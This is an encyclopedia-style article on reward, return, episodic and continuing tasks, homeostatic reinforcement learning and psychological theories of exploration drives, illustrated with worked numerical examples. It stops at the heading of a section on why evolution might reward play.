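# Intrinsic motivation and non-terminating reward signals in reinforcement learning

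## Reward, return and the ways a task can end

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Over many attempts, the program shifts towards actions that raise the score. The score usually represents an outcome the designer wants, such as winning a game. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built programs that score points for exploring or learning, whatever the outcome. The idea comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. Food stops being rewarding once an animal has eaten enough, but there is no obvious point at which exploration does. A program that pursues only its score may therefore keep exploring long after its designer wants it to stop.

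### A robot and a charger

Suppose a robot in an office building must find its charger. The part of the robot that learns is the agent, and everything else is its environment, including the corridors, the charging dock, and even the robot's own wheels and battery. At each time step the agent receives a state, which describes the situation (the room the robot is in and how much charge it has), and picks an action, here a move to a neighbouring room. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward. The designer writes the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers, and learning changes only the policy.

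Say that each move costs 1 point, except that the move onto the dock pays 10. The agent does not try to maximise the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards it expects from now on, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that docks on its third move has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, while one that takes a longer route and docks on its fifth has a return of about 3.1. A state's value is the return expected from that state under a given policy, and most learning algorithms work by estimating values.

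With discounting, the robot gets a higher return by reaching the goal sooner. If γ were 1 and moves carried no penalty, routes of three moves and three thousand moves would both have a return of 10. Discounting also keeps sums finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 1/(1 − γ) with it, which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

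Finding the charger is an episodic task: the robot's experience is divided into separate attempts, and it returns to a starting point after each one. Patrolling the building day and night, with recharging as one of its chores, is a continuing task. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether rewards after a reset matter, as they do only in continuing tasks. Its example is a cleaning robot that can ask someone to put it back on its charging dock when it is trapped by cables. The request resets the robot's situation, but the task continues and the robot is penalized for the interruption.

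Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, written for a widely used library of test environments, divides episodic tasks into finite-horizon tasks, which stop after a fixed number of steps, and indefinite-horizon tasks, which must stop eventually but can do so at any step. The search for the charger is an indefinite-horizon task.

One formula covers both episodic and continuing tasks if the terminal state, which ends the episode, is treated by convention as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives zero reward forever. The robot that docks on its third move then collects −1, −1, 10, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and the infinite discounted sum is still 6.2. A terminal state always has a value of 0 because every reward after it is zero.

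Whether a return of zero after termination is attractive depends on what the agent could have had instead. A robot that wanders forever at −1 a step has a return of −10, so docking is far better. Adding 3 to every reward reverses this, because wandering then yields 2 a step and returns 20, while docking on the third move returns only 14.3. In a continuing task, the same change would add 30 to the value of every state under every policy, leaving the ranking of policies unchanged. This is why Wan and colleagues say that a shared offset changes the underlying problem only in episodic tasks, though the algorithms they tested still learned poorly with such offsets in continuing tasks.

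The convention also affects what agents learn. Wan and colleagues removed the time limits from standard simulated robot tasks and Atari games, and treated each fall as an ordinary event that incurred a 10-point penalty and a reset. On these continuing tasks, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained on the episodic versions because they chose actions that brought more reward but led to more frequent resets. This makes sense because a fall in the continuing version only subtracts points, instead of ending all future reward as it does in the episodic version.

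### Intrinsic is not the same as internal

Extrinsic reward is given for an outcome separable from the activity, such as points, food or a solved task. Intrinsic reward is given for a property of the activity or experience itself, such as its novelty or what the agent learns from it. The 10 points for docking are extrinsic, while a point for entering a room the robot has rarely visited would be intrinsic.

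Computer scientists have often used "intrinsic" as a synonym for "internal". Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, call this a confusion and illustrate the difference with children doing homework. One child works hard because his parents will punish him otherwise. His motive is external, and it is extrinsic because he works for a separable outcome. Another works hard because he believes it will get him the job he dreams of. His motive is internal because nobody is pressing him, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to the job. A third child enjoys the maths problems as much as a video game, and only his motive is both internal and intrinsic. Motives can also mix, or one can serve another. For example, a child who dislikes cycling may cycle to the tennis court because he loves tennis. His motive for cycling is internal and extrinsic, but his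 motive for playing tennis is intrinsic.

A reward for restoring the robot's battery charge is likewise internal but not intrinsic. It is internal because it depends on a gauge inside the robot's own casing. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the search for food or water to keep the metabolism in balance as a typical non-intrinsic motivation, and the search for surprising situations of any kind as a typical intrinsic one.

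Location is an even worse guide given how reinforcement learning works. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the agent is only the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning. On this view, all reward signals arise inside the animal or robot, including those triggered by a pat on the head, but reach the agent from outside. The learning process handles them identically, wherever they come from.

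Researchers disagree about whether there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Oudeyer and Kaplan worry that defining intrinsic motivation as doing something "for its own sake" can be circular, and they offer a stricter test taken from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. Under this test, a reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it saw, without regard to what the information means. A bonus for surprise passes because it would work the same way on a thermometer as on a camera, while a bonus for battery charge fails because someone had to know which channel was the battery. Barto sees a continuum based on how directly a behavior bears on an animal's evolutionary success. Eating bears on it directly and play by a long and uncertain route, and he calls rewards intrinsic when the route is long. His account suits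 animals, but the stricter test is easier to apply to a robot because its reward function can be read.

### Four senses in which a reward can end

"The reward ends" can mean that the reward falls to zero at satiation, that it fades with experience, that the episode terminates, or that a completion signal arrives. Each can happen without the others, but people confuse them because they coincide in simple cases. When a robot docks, for example, its reward stops, the episode ends and a light comes on.

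Satiation is the point at which more of the same outcome brings no reward or a negative one. If the patrolling robot is rewarded for each percentage point of charge it gains, the reward stops at 100 per cent, but the patrol continues. The reward for charging does not fade with repetition, because once the battery runs down, recharging earns as much as it did the first time. If the robot cannot read its own gauge, it cannot tell from a reward of zero that the battery is full, because it also earns zero in any empty corridor. Reward works this way in drive-reduction theories, where it comes from relieving a bodily deficit.

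Some rewards fade and, unlike an appetite, do not recover with rest. Suppose the robot receives a simple novelty bonus of 1/√n points on its nth visit to a room. It gets 1 point on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The bonus never reaches zero, no particular visit marks the room as finished, and the episode continues however small the bonus becomes. Oudeyer and Kaplan call mechanisms of this type adaptive motivation, in which the same situation is more or less interesting depending on when in its development the agent encounters it.

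If the robot's battery runs flat in the basement and the designer has made a flat battery a terminal state, the episode terminates, even though the robot has not found the charger, has not recharged, and would still have earned the full 10 points for docking. Termination covers failure as well as success. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists both among its examples, along with a robot falling down. Termination is also distinct from physically returning the robot to the start. The two usually coincide in practice, but as *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets* (2025) notes, they are independent events, and several resets can occur within one episode.

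A completion signal is an event, reward or observation from which the agent can tell that its task is finished. Suppose a green lamp on the dock lights on contact, and the designer rewards the robot for every minute it stays there. After the lamp lights, the episode continues and the robot keeps receiving reward at the same rate.

Studies of robot navigation show that this last kind of ending matters a great deal and often goes wrong. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended giving every agent a "done" action, arguing that an agent should understand that it has reached the goal, not merely stumble on it. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) applies such a rule. The robot must come within 0.2 metres of the goal and choose to stop, and it fails if it hasn't stopped after 500 steps. The agent has to signal the end of the task itself because the environment doesn't.

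Agents differ considerably in how reliably they end an episode correctly after reaching the goal. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, ran 20 models through 1,000 simulated episodes in which the models saw only camera images and were not told whether their actions had succeeded. They scored separately whether a model reached the goal and whether it also ended the episode with a correct report. Models that reached the goal about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points on the second, stricter score. One model reached the goal about as often as another but then continued past it without ending the episode.

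A signal that a task is complete can also be false. The navigation system in *HarnessVLN* (2026) checks its distance from the target before it stops. In one run, the robot had to go down the stairs and enter the room on the left. The check passed because the estimated target was just under a metre away, but the robot stopped 6.48 metres from the real goal.

### Rewards without a finish

A non-terminating reward is one that stays obtainable however long the agent acts. It has no satiation point and does not fade to nothing as experience accumulates. Earning it neither ends the episode nor signals that a task is complete. The episode may still end for other reasons. If a guard switches a robot off at six o'clock, the robot stops earning reward, but the reward it had already earned did not affect when it was switched off.

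Whether a reward meets this definition can depend on the environment as much as on the formula. The 1/√n bonus shrinks towards zero in a building of fifty rooms that never change, but it persists if new rooms keep opening. Non-terminating rewards can also be extrinsic, such as a reward for every metre a robot walks forward.

Barto illustrates the difference with two searches. Someone looking for a particular web site stops on finding it, while someone looking for the best-tasting wine must, at least in principle, sample every variety. He likens reinforcement learning to the search for wine because it maximises and does not seek an equilibrium. This is right about the mathematics, but a maximiser can also carry out the web site search if the designer sets the stopping point by making the site a terminal state.

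The learning rule shows how little else there is for it to come from. After each step, a typical algorithm moves its estimate of the current state's value towards a target:

target = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and d is 1 if that state is terminal and 0 otherwise. When d is 1, the target is just r, which implements the convention that every reward after a terminal state is zero.

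Until version 0.26, the library that the Farama Foundation documents used a single "done" flag for both true endings and external time limits, which made the two easy to confuse. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed the effect of this confusion in a small grid with a 50-point goal in one corner and a 20-point goal in the opposite corner. The agent lost 1 point per move and had at most three steps per attempt. An agent that treated the timeout as a true ending always headed for the nearest goal, even when it didn't have enough time to reach it. When the researchers kept counting future value at the timeout, the agent learned to head for the 50-point goal from anywhere, which is the best policy if time is unlimited. With the same correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million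 steps.

Researchers now treat this correction as standard practice, and some also let d take values between 0 and 1. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies future rewards by a fraction that shrinks as the agent breaks safety constraints, while the simulation continues.

The target contains no term for success. Docking and a flat battery both set d to 1, so their targets differ only in r. The green lamp appears only as part of the description of s′, so it matters only if it helps the agent predict reward or termination. If the designer forgets to make the dock a terminal state, the robot can repeatedly lose 1 point by backing off and gain 10 by docking again, which raises the value of standing next to the dock from 10 points to about 48.

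## Homeostatic reward and how it stops at satiation

A hungry rat eats for a while and then stops, even if food remains and no terminal state has ended the episode. In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull explained this with drive-reduction theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s. An animal's body works only within narrow ranges of temperature, blood sugar and water, and homeostasis is the process of staying within them. Each variable has an ideal value, called its setpoint. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) explains that, in Hull's theory, a need is a departure from the setpoint and a drive links that need to the behavior that meets it. Outcomes are rewarding in this theory because they reduce drives.

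Several facts did not fit Hull's theory. Animals eat and drink before they are short of food or water. Money and a light that predicts food are both rewarding, though neither fills a bodily deficit. Animals do not find food injected into a vein rewarding, even though it does fill a deficit. The psychologist Robert White also doubted that the theory could explain exploration, an objection discussed in the next section. Finally, Hull gave no mathematical account of how an animal short of water chooses the actions that lead to it.

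### The drive function

Reinforcement learning explains how an agent finds its way to reward but takes the reward itself as given. Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), joined the two theories by turning drive into a formula, and they developed the idea in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Their drive function is

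D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

H is the internal state, a list of regulated variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as blood sugar and temperature. The starred values are their setpoints. The vertical bars drop the minus sign, so that too much counts the same as too little. The exponent n controls how heavily large deviations count compared with small ones, and m rescales the total. Setting both to 2 gives Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between the internal state and the setpoint. (The 2014 text attributes this to exponents of 1, which actually give the plain sum of the deviations.)

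The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

K is the effect of the outcome on each variable, for example the sugar that a meal adds to the blood.

Suppose an agent with one need is three meals short of its setpoint, and its drive is the squared deviation (n = 2, m = 1). Its drive starts at 9. The first three meals reduce it to 4, 1 and 0, and a fourth raises it to 1. Reward is the reduction in drive, so the four meals give rewards of 5, 3, 1 and −1. The designer doesn't need to program a stopping rule, because the fourth meal gives a negative reward.

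The reward for a single portion also rises and then falls as the portion grows. A portion worth three meals gives a reward of 9, one worth four gives 8, and one worth seven gives −7. Older models multiplied the size of a meal by the animal's hunger, so a larger portion always gave more reward. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing this difference experimentally. Their formula also makes the agent risk-averse. One certain meal gives a reward of 5, while a coin toss between no meal and two meals gives 0 or 8, an average of 4.

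The exponents determine which facts about animals the formula reproduces. Hungrier rats work harder for the same food, and thirst makes food less attractive. Squared deviation captures the effect of hunger, as the falling rewards show, but it adds the needs up separately, so thirst does not change the reward for a meal. Euclidean distance captures the effect of thirst. If an agent is three meals and four drinks short, a meal reduces the distance from 5 to about 4.47, giving a reward of about 0.53. Without thirst, each of the three meals would give a reward of 1, so Euclidean distance misses the effect of hunger. Exponents with n > m > 1 capture both effects, as the 2014 paper states. The 2011 paper and the 2025 perspective print m > n, which would make the first meal less rewarding than the last.

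### Why maximising reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent which maximises its discounted homeostatic reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the setpoint. Call the drive at the start D₀, after one step D₁, and so on. The return is then

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

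G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket is the sum of discounted deviations. The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so any policy that maximizes the return also minimizes this sum.

With γ = 0.9, an agent that eats three meals in a row has a return of 5 + 2.7 + 0.81 = 8.51. The bracketed sum is 4 + 0.9 = 4.9, which gives the same return, 9 − 0.1 × 4.9 = 8.51. If the agent waits one step before eating, the bracketed sum grows to 13.41 and the return falls to 7.66.

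Without discounting, the preference disappears. When γ is 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero and the drive reductions sum to the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happened in between. The total is 9 whether the agent eats at once, eats after a delay, or first starves until it is ten meals short, with a drive of 100, and then eats until sated. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk over hills in which each metre down earns a point and each metre up loses one, so the total depends only on where the walk starts and ends. A walker who gives more weight to the near future will go straight down and stay at the bottom for as long as possible.

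From this they conclude that animals must discount the future to stay healthy. The argument holds for an agent rewarded for changes in its drive. But if a designer instead made the reward at each step the negative of the current drive, delay would lower the total reward even with γ = 1. So the theorem shows only that this particular reward requires discounting, not that every self-regulating creature needs it.

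*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) independently supports Keramati and Gutkin's reward formula. It studies a general class of problems in which the agent carries a running quantity, called its stock, and the objective depends on both the stock and future rewards. In the homeostatic case, the stock is the deviation from the setpoint, and the general method for turning these problems into ordinary reinforcement learning yields exactly this formula.

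The theorem also caps the return at D₀, which is 9 in the example, however long the agent lives, because the bracket is never negative. The patrolling robot that earns points for gaining charge has no such cap, because it loses nothing when its battery drains and can refill it repeatedly. Under homeostatic reward, the robot loses as many points when the battery drains as it earns by refilling it, and discounting makes the full cycle a net loss because the drain comes first. Some AI safety researchers have proposed homeostatic goals for this kind of reason, as a later section describes. Potential-based shaping, also covered later, relies on a similar cancellation but places γ inside the difference, so the intermediate terms cancel even with discounting.

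### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory could not explain why animals deliberately leave their setpoint. Mansfield and Cunningham (1980) gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The animals' temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance of the injection.

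Keramati and Gutkin simulated this learned response to ethanol's cooling effect in 2014. At the cue, an agent could start a warming response or do nothing, and the ethanol followed an hour later either way. The reward for each choice was the discounted sum of drive reductions over the next 24 hours. Across 500 simulated agents, the warming response became more common and the temperature drop faded. When no ethanol followed the cue, the learned response pushed the temperature above the setpoint, as it had in the animals.

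Warming up early reduces reward at first, because it moves the agent away from its setpoint. The 2011 paper shows why it can still be the better choice. Suppose the agent expects to cool by 2 degrees. If it does nothing, it will deviate by 0 and then 2 degrees, giving squared drives of 0 and 4. If it warms up by 1 degree first, it will be 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold, giving drives of 1 and 1. When γ is close to 1, the best policy is to warm up by half the expected drop. This result depends on the curvature of the drive function. If drive were plain distance from the setpoint, both plans would add up to 2, and discounting would favor doing nothing.

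The simulated agents had only two options, one of which was a ready-made remedy, so the result shows that homeostatic reward can select the right response but not how an animal comes to have it. Keramati and Gutkin make the bolder prediction that animals can also learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold. Testing this could distinguish their theory from the rival theory of predictive homeostasis, or allostasis, which treats anticipatory responses as reflexes.

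### When taste misleads

Rats quickly learn to run down an alley to drink milk, but not to have milk delivered straight into the stomach. The deficit shrinks either way, so drive reduction alone cannot explain the difference. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that, before digestion, the brain uses taste and smell to estimate K, the change the food will make to the internal state, and calculates the reward from that estimate. The internal state later changes by the true amount.

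A 1969 experiment by McFarland separated what makes an animal start working for water from what makes it stop. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and into the stomach for another. The animals that could taste the water switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then tapered off. The others never learned to use it. When McFarland divided the water between the mouth and the stomach in varying proportions, the total amount determined when the animals stopped, regardless of the split. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced both results in simulation. In their model, the agent learns to peck from the taste of the water and stops when its body has enough.

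The theorem holds only if the estimates are right on average. Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no calories. Suppose the agent that is three meals short mistakes each portion of saccharin for a meal. It calculates a reward of 5 for every portion because it remains three meals short. Even though the formula is homeostatic, this reward continues without bringing the agent closer to satiation until the agent learns to correct its estimate.

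For foods loaded with fat, sugar or salt, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus T to the reward:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

With a bonus of 2, the meals in the earlier example give rewards of 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1, so the agent eats four meals and stops one unit above its setpoint. In general, with squared deviation, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), or making the agent underestimate how full it is by that amount. In the simulation, agents started 50 units below the setpoint. They settled at it when they had normal food and above it when they had tastier food with the same nutritional content. They also preferred the tastier food when they could choose.

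Eating stops in this example only because squared deviation makes the penalty for each extra meal larger than the last. With plain distance, every meal past the setpoint would carry a penalty of 1, so a bonus of 2 would always exceed it and the agent would never stop eating. Keramati and Gutkin chose the bonus to match evidence that stimulating the brain's reward circuits causes eating long after energy needs are met. Their simulation shows how satiation could fail in this way, but it does not test whether binge eating in people has this cause.

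### Why satiation does not last

In the simplest version of the model, the agent eats three meals, reaches its setpoint and never needs to act again. Laurençon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, object that a real body keeps using up what it has taken in. If the agent burns one meal's worth of energy a day, its drive rises from 0 to 1 the day after it is full. This rise gives a reward of −1, and the next meal again gives a reward of +1.

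A simulation in the 2014 paper shows this rhythm. Each lever press delivered 1 gram of a substance in the first hour and 0.125 grams in the second. In the first hour, the agent pressed, waited while its level fell, and pressed again. When the dose shrank, the agent still expected the large one, so it waited its usual interval before pressing. It then pressed in a rapid burst until its level returned to the setpoint, and settled into a steady rate slower than the burst but faster than in the first hour. Older models, in which an animal responds whenever its level falls below the setpoint, predict no burst.

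Laurençon and colleagues made the drift part of the theory, so the internal variables change continuously even when the agent does nothing. The agent also gets tired and has to sleep. The theorem still holds. The return equals the current drive plus ln(γ) times the discounted drive over the rest of the agent's life, and ln(γ) is negative when γ is below 1.

Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, tested such an agent in a square world with two resources and setpoints of 1 and 2. The agent could sense its deviations from the setpoints but initially had no information about where the resources were or how its body would respond to its actions. Early on, its levels fell below zero, which the simulation treated as shock rather than death. After about 3,000 iterations, neither level fell below 1 again. By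 14,000 iterations, the agent walked directly to a resource whenever it ran low, and its levels stayed close to their setpoints between visits. The task was easy because the resources never moved or ran out. Still, the experiment shows an agent resting and resuming in a task with no terminal state, where a lack of reward indicates temporary satiation.

### Homeostatic agents trained with deep learning

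The reward for the same meal depends on how hungry the agent is, so the agent's state has to include its internal variables. Keramati and Gutkin warned in 2011 that this would create too many states for learning to be practical, and suggested that a suitable approximation could help. Deep neural networks now provide one. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), for example, a network receives the agent's internal state and its observations of the environment, and in one version also a partner's state. The agent's reward is proportional to the change in its drive from one step to the next.

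Experiments support that choice of reward. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) trained networks to control a simulated body's movements using only rewards computed from the agent's local information. They compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies, and the difference in drive performed best. According to Laurencon and colleagues, the same researchers found that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behavior. The formulas predict this result, because such a reward is the same whether the agent is full or hungry.

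Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin report in their 2025 perspective that researchers have since trained homeostatic agents on camera images and on combinations of senses, and have run them on a real robot. Whole-body movement emerged as a side effect, since an agent that needs food has to get to it. They also highlight work by Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the next action, which made learning more efficient in complex environments. When needs interact, the best policy may increase a deviation for a while, as when a fever helps the body fight an infection.

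*Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) found that agents that minimized a combination of homeostatic errors and the effort of moving planned ahead when resources were sparse, for example by stocking up. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* describes an agent modelled on desert lizards that balances temperature with energy, hydration, security and mating. It was more efficient and stable than a control agent that could not sense its internal state, and it served its needs more fairly. Although the title uses the term "intrinsically motivated", the agent's motivation to regulate temperature and energy is internal, not intrinsic in the sense used here.

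Some researchers think recurring needs could sustain learning without any reward for novelty. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) discuss homeostasis as an open-ended objective, which they class as an extrinsic motivation. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* makes the stronger claim that agents can keep acquiring new behaviors from bodily information and motivation alone. Although each meal ends an episode of hunger, learning could continue because an agent in a changing world may need a new skill to get its next meal.

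Yoshida and colleagues treat homeostatic and intrinsic rewards as complementary. An agent that has found water must keep drinking there while it searches for food, and a reward for visiting unexplored places could speed up the search. Homeostatic theory does not itself provide that reward. Keramati and Gutkin limited their 2014 theory to rewards backed by a regulatory system, and said that social rewards and novelty still had to be explained. The 2025 perspective cites new evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates hunger and thirst, also track an animal's social state, but it cites no comparable evidence for novelty.

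## Whether the urge to explore is a need like hunger

A homeostatic agent stops eating because another meal would move it away from its setpoint. Exploration might work the same way, with a setpoint for novelty instead of food. Psychologists argued about this in the 1950s, after experiments in which animals worked hard just for something to look at, handle or explore.

### Animals that worked without food

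In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without any extrinsic reward. According to Singh, Lewis and colleagues in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, his paper was the first to use the term "intrinsically motivated". They also write that rats will endure the pain of crossing an electrified grid to explore a new space, and that hungry rats will, under certain conditions, explore instead of eating.

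The encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives* describes many experiments of this kind. In one, monkeys faced a board with pairs of metal screw eyes, red ones that came out easily and green ones that were fixed in place. Within a few sessions the monkeys were reaching for the red ones and mostly ignoring the green, although their only reward was a few seconds of handling a piece of metal. In another, rats learned to tell bright from dark when each correct choice earned them 60 seconds in a maze.

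The urge to explore seems to be innate, but this doesn't distinguish it from hunger, which is also innate. Under Hull's drive-reduction theory, the urge could instead be learned. A light that predicts food becomes rewarding in its own right, and exploration may become rewarding in the same way because it has led to food in the past. But infant monkeys handle objects within days of birth, and by two or three months they will learn simple problems for the chance to do so, which leaves little time for such an association to form. A learned reward also loses its effect unless food keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore remains rewarding without any food.

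The simplest fix was to add more drives. Harlow proposed a drive to manipulate objects, and others proposed drives to explore and to be active.

### White's objection

Robert White, in *Motivation reconsidered* (1959), argued that these additions would change the idea of a drive beyond recognition. In Barto's summary of White's reasons, exploration does not come from a shortage in the body, as hunger does. It also has no consummatory act, meaning an act that satisfies the drive, as eating satisfies hunger. Instead, interest in a new place fades gradually.

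White's remaining objection is that Hull tied reward to a fall in drive, whereas an exploring animal seeks out novelty, which raises the supposed drive. If the drive falls as a place becomes familiar, then under Hull's theory the reward for exploring would be boredom.

White thought Hull's theory was incomplete, not wrong. He proposed that exploration, manipulation and activity all express a need to deal effectively with the environment, which he called effectance motivation. This motivation fills an animal's "spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis". Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) point to a similar, earlier idea from the psychologist Robert Woodworth, who took the word "drive" from mechanics. In 1918 he wrote that animals come equipped to be active and explore, and he stressed the pleasure of making things happen.

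### Whether exploration meets a deficit

No one has found an organ that becomes depleted when an animal stops exploring, but the deficit could lie in what the animal knows. Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *Intrinsically motivated machines*, describe two theories of this type. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) held that people are motivated to reduce conflicts between their existing ideas and the situations they perceive. Jerome Kagan argued in 1972 that reducing uncertainty is a primary human motive. George Loewenstein's information-gap theory (1994) similarly treats curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know.

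Critics replied that people also deliberately increase their uncertainty. The pleasure of removing it later doesn't explain this under the homeostatic formula, because picking up a puzzle and solving it is a net loss of reward, just like draining a battery and refilling it. An agent whose drive is its uncertainty therefore does better to leave the puzzle alone.

An agent that gained points for reducing uncertainty and lost none for increasing it could collect reward forever by repeatedly becoming uncertain and then resolving the uncertainty. This reward would have no stopping point, unlike hunger, which eating satisfies.

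Experiments that deprived animals of stimulation provide better evidence for a deficit. Researchers shut monkeys in a lit, empty box for two, four or eight hours, then unlocked a small door through which they could see other monkeys. The longer the confinement, the more often the monkeys opened the door. Monkeys in a dark cage pressed a lever for a flash of light, more often after longer deprivation and less often as a session went on. Rats that could control their own cage lighting gave themselves nearly the same amount of light each day.

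*Stimulation Drives* treats this as a sign of homeostasis and describes the drive as one for stimulation. On this view, animals don't explore in order to learn, though they may learn as a result. The lighting experiments could reflect a specific need for light, so they provide little evidence about exploration. The door experiment is harder to dismiss, because the monkeys were keener to see outside after a longer wait. White was right that exploration doesn't correct a shortage in the body's tissues, but something could still build up while an animal goes without exploring.

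### Whether exploring ever finishes

Daniel Berlyne distinguished specific curiosity, the wish for a particular piece of information, from diversive curiosity, the wish for stimulation of almost any kind. Someone with specific curiosity, such as a person who can't remember an actor's name, looks up the answer and stops. Finding the name satisfies the urge as completely as a meal satisfies hunger, and it also signals completion. White's claim that exploration has no consummatory act is therefore too general.

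Gradual fading doesn't clearly separate exploration from hunger either, because the homeostatic agent's reward also shrank with each meal. Interest in a single object can also disappear quickly. A rat touches and sniffs a new object in its cage often at first, but much less within a few minutes. Chimpanzees lose interest in new objects in a similar way. Even Harlow's paper on the puzzle-solving monkeys had "satiation of response" in its title.

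Unlike hunger, the rat's interest can return before a deficit has had time to build up. If the experimenter adds another object, the rat starts investigating again at once. This may explain why animals can seem tireless in some experiments and easily bored in others. Monkeys held open a spring-loaded door for several hours a day, day after day, when it gave them a view of a changing scene. There was always something new to look at, whereas an object in a cage stays the same.

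### Whether boredom is fullness or hunger

White's point about boredom depends on comparing a bored animal to one that has eaten enough. A defender of drives could reply that a bored animal is instead hungry for stimulation, and that exploration relieves the hunger.

One experiment tested whether rats explore to get away from the familiar or to reach something new. Rats in a T-shaped maze usually enter the arm they didn't visit last time, which fits both explanations. To separate the two, the experimenters held rats behind a glass door in the stem, where they could see one black arm and one white arm. They then took the rats out and replaced one arm so that both were the same color. The rats had already seen both colors, so avoidance of the familiar should have left them with no preference, but almost all entered the replaced arm. They were attracted to the change, although they may also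 have been bored with the maze as a whole.

Optimal-level theories treat boredom as a deficit but don't assume that more novelty is always better. Berlyne held that novelty is most rewarding at moderate levels and becomes unpleasant at higher ones. Joseph Hunt described an optimal level of incongruity between what people perceive and what they are used to, and Donald Hebb described an optimal level of bodily arousal.

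These theories fit the drive function if the setpoint for stimulation is above zero. Suppose an animal's setpoint is 5 and its bare cage provides 2. A toy that raises the level to 4 is rewarding because it cuts the deviation from 3 to 1. A large dog at close range that raises the level to 9 increases the deviation from 3 to 4, so the animal backs away. White's argument therefore refutes only theories in which the ideal amount of stimulation is zero, because in an optimal-level theory an increase can be rewarding and boredom is never the goal.

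A fixed setpoint would still let the animal settle down for good once it found the right level, but William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise found evidence in 1957 that the preferred level shifts. They put rats one at a time in a figure-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes on its walls, which look much the same to a rat running past, and the other had vertical stripes, which give a changing pattern. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, while those that started with the vertical stripes rarely switched. In another experiment, rats choosing between horizontal stripes and plain walls shifted towards the stripes, which ruled out a special liking for vertical lines.

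Dember and Earl explained the shift by proposing that an animal prefers things slightly more complex than it is used to, a level they called the pacer. Experience then makes those things simpler for the animal, so the pacer rises. If a rat is used to complexity 3 and prefers 4, time spent at 4 will make it prefer 5. Because the setpoint rises each time the rat reaches it, the rat never settles while something more complex is available.

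The one-way shift is the most telling part of this result, because if the rats had simply become bored with their current loop, those that started with vertical stripes should have moved to the horizontal ones just as readily. The theory also fits infant chimpanzees, which retreat from a strange object at first but explore more and more as experimenters show them a series of new objects.

Two loops are a weak test, though. The theory needs a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on what the animal chooses, since otherwise any choice can count as the optimal level. Sheldon (1969) wrote that nobody had tested the optimal-level idea directly, in part because researchers lacked a way to vary novelty. He measured novelty as the proportion of a situation's stimulation that differed from the animal's previous experience. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, tried to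 express the psychological theories of intrinsic motivation in the terms of reinforcement learning, and judged them too vague to put into practice and sometimes inconsistent.

### Why evolution might reward play

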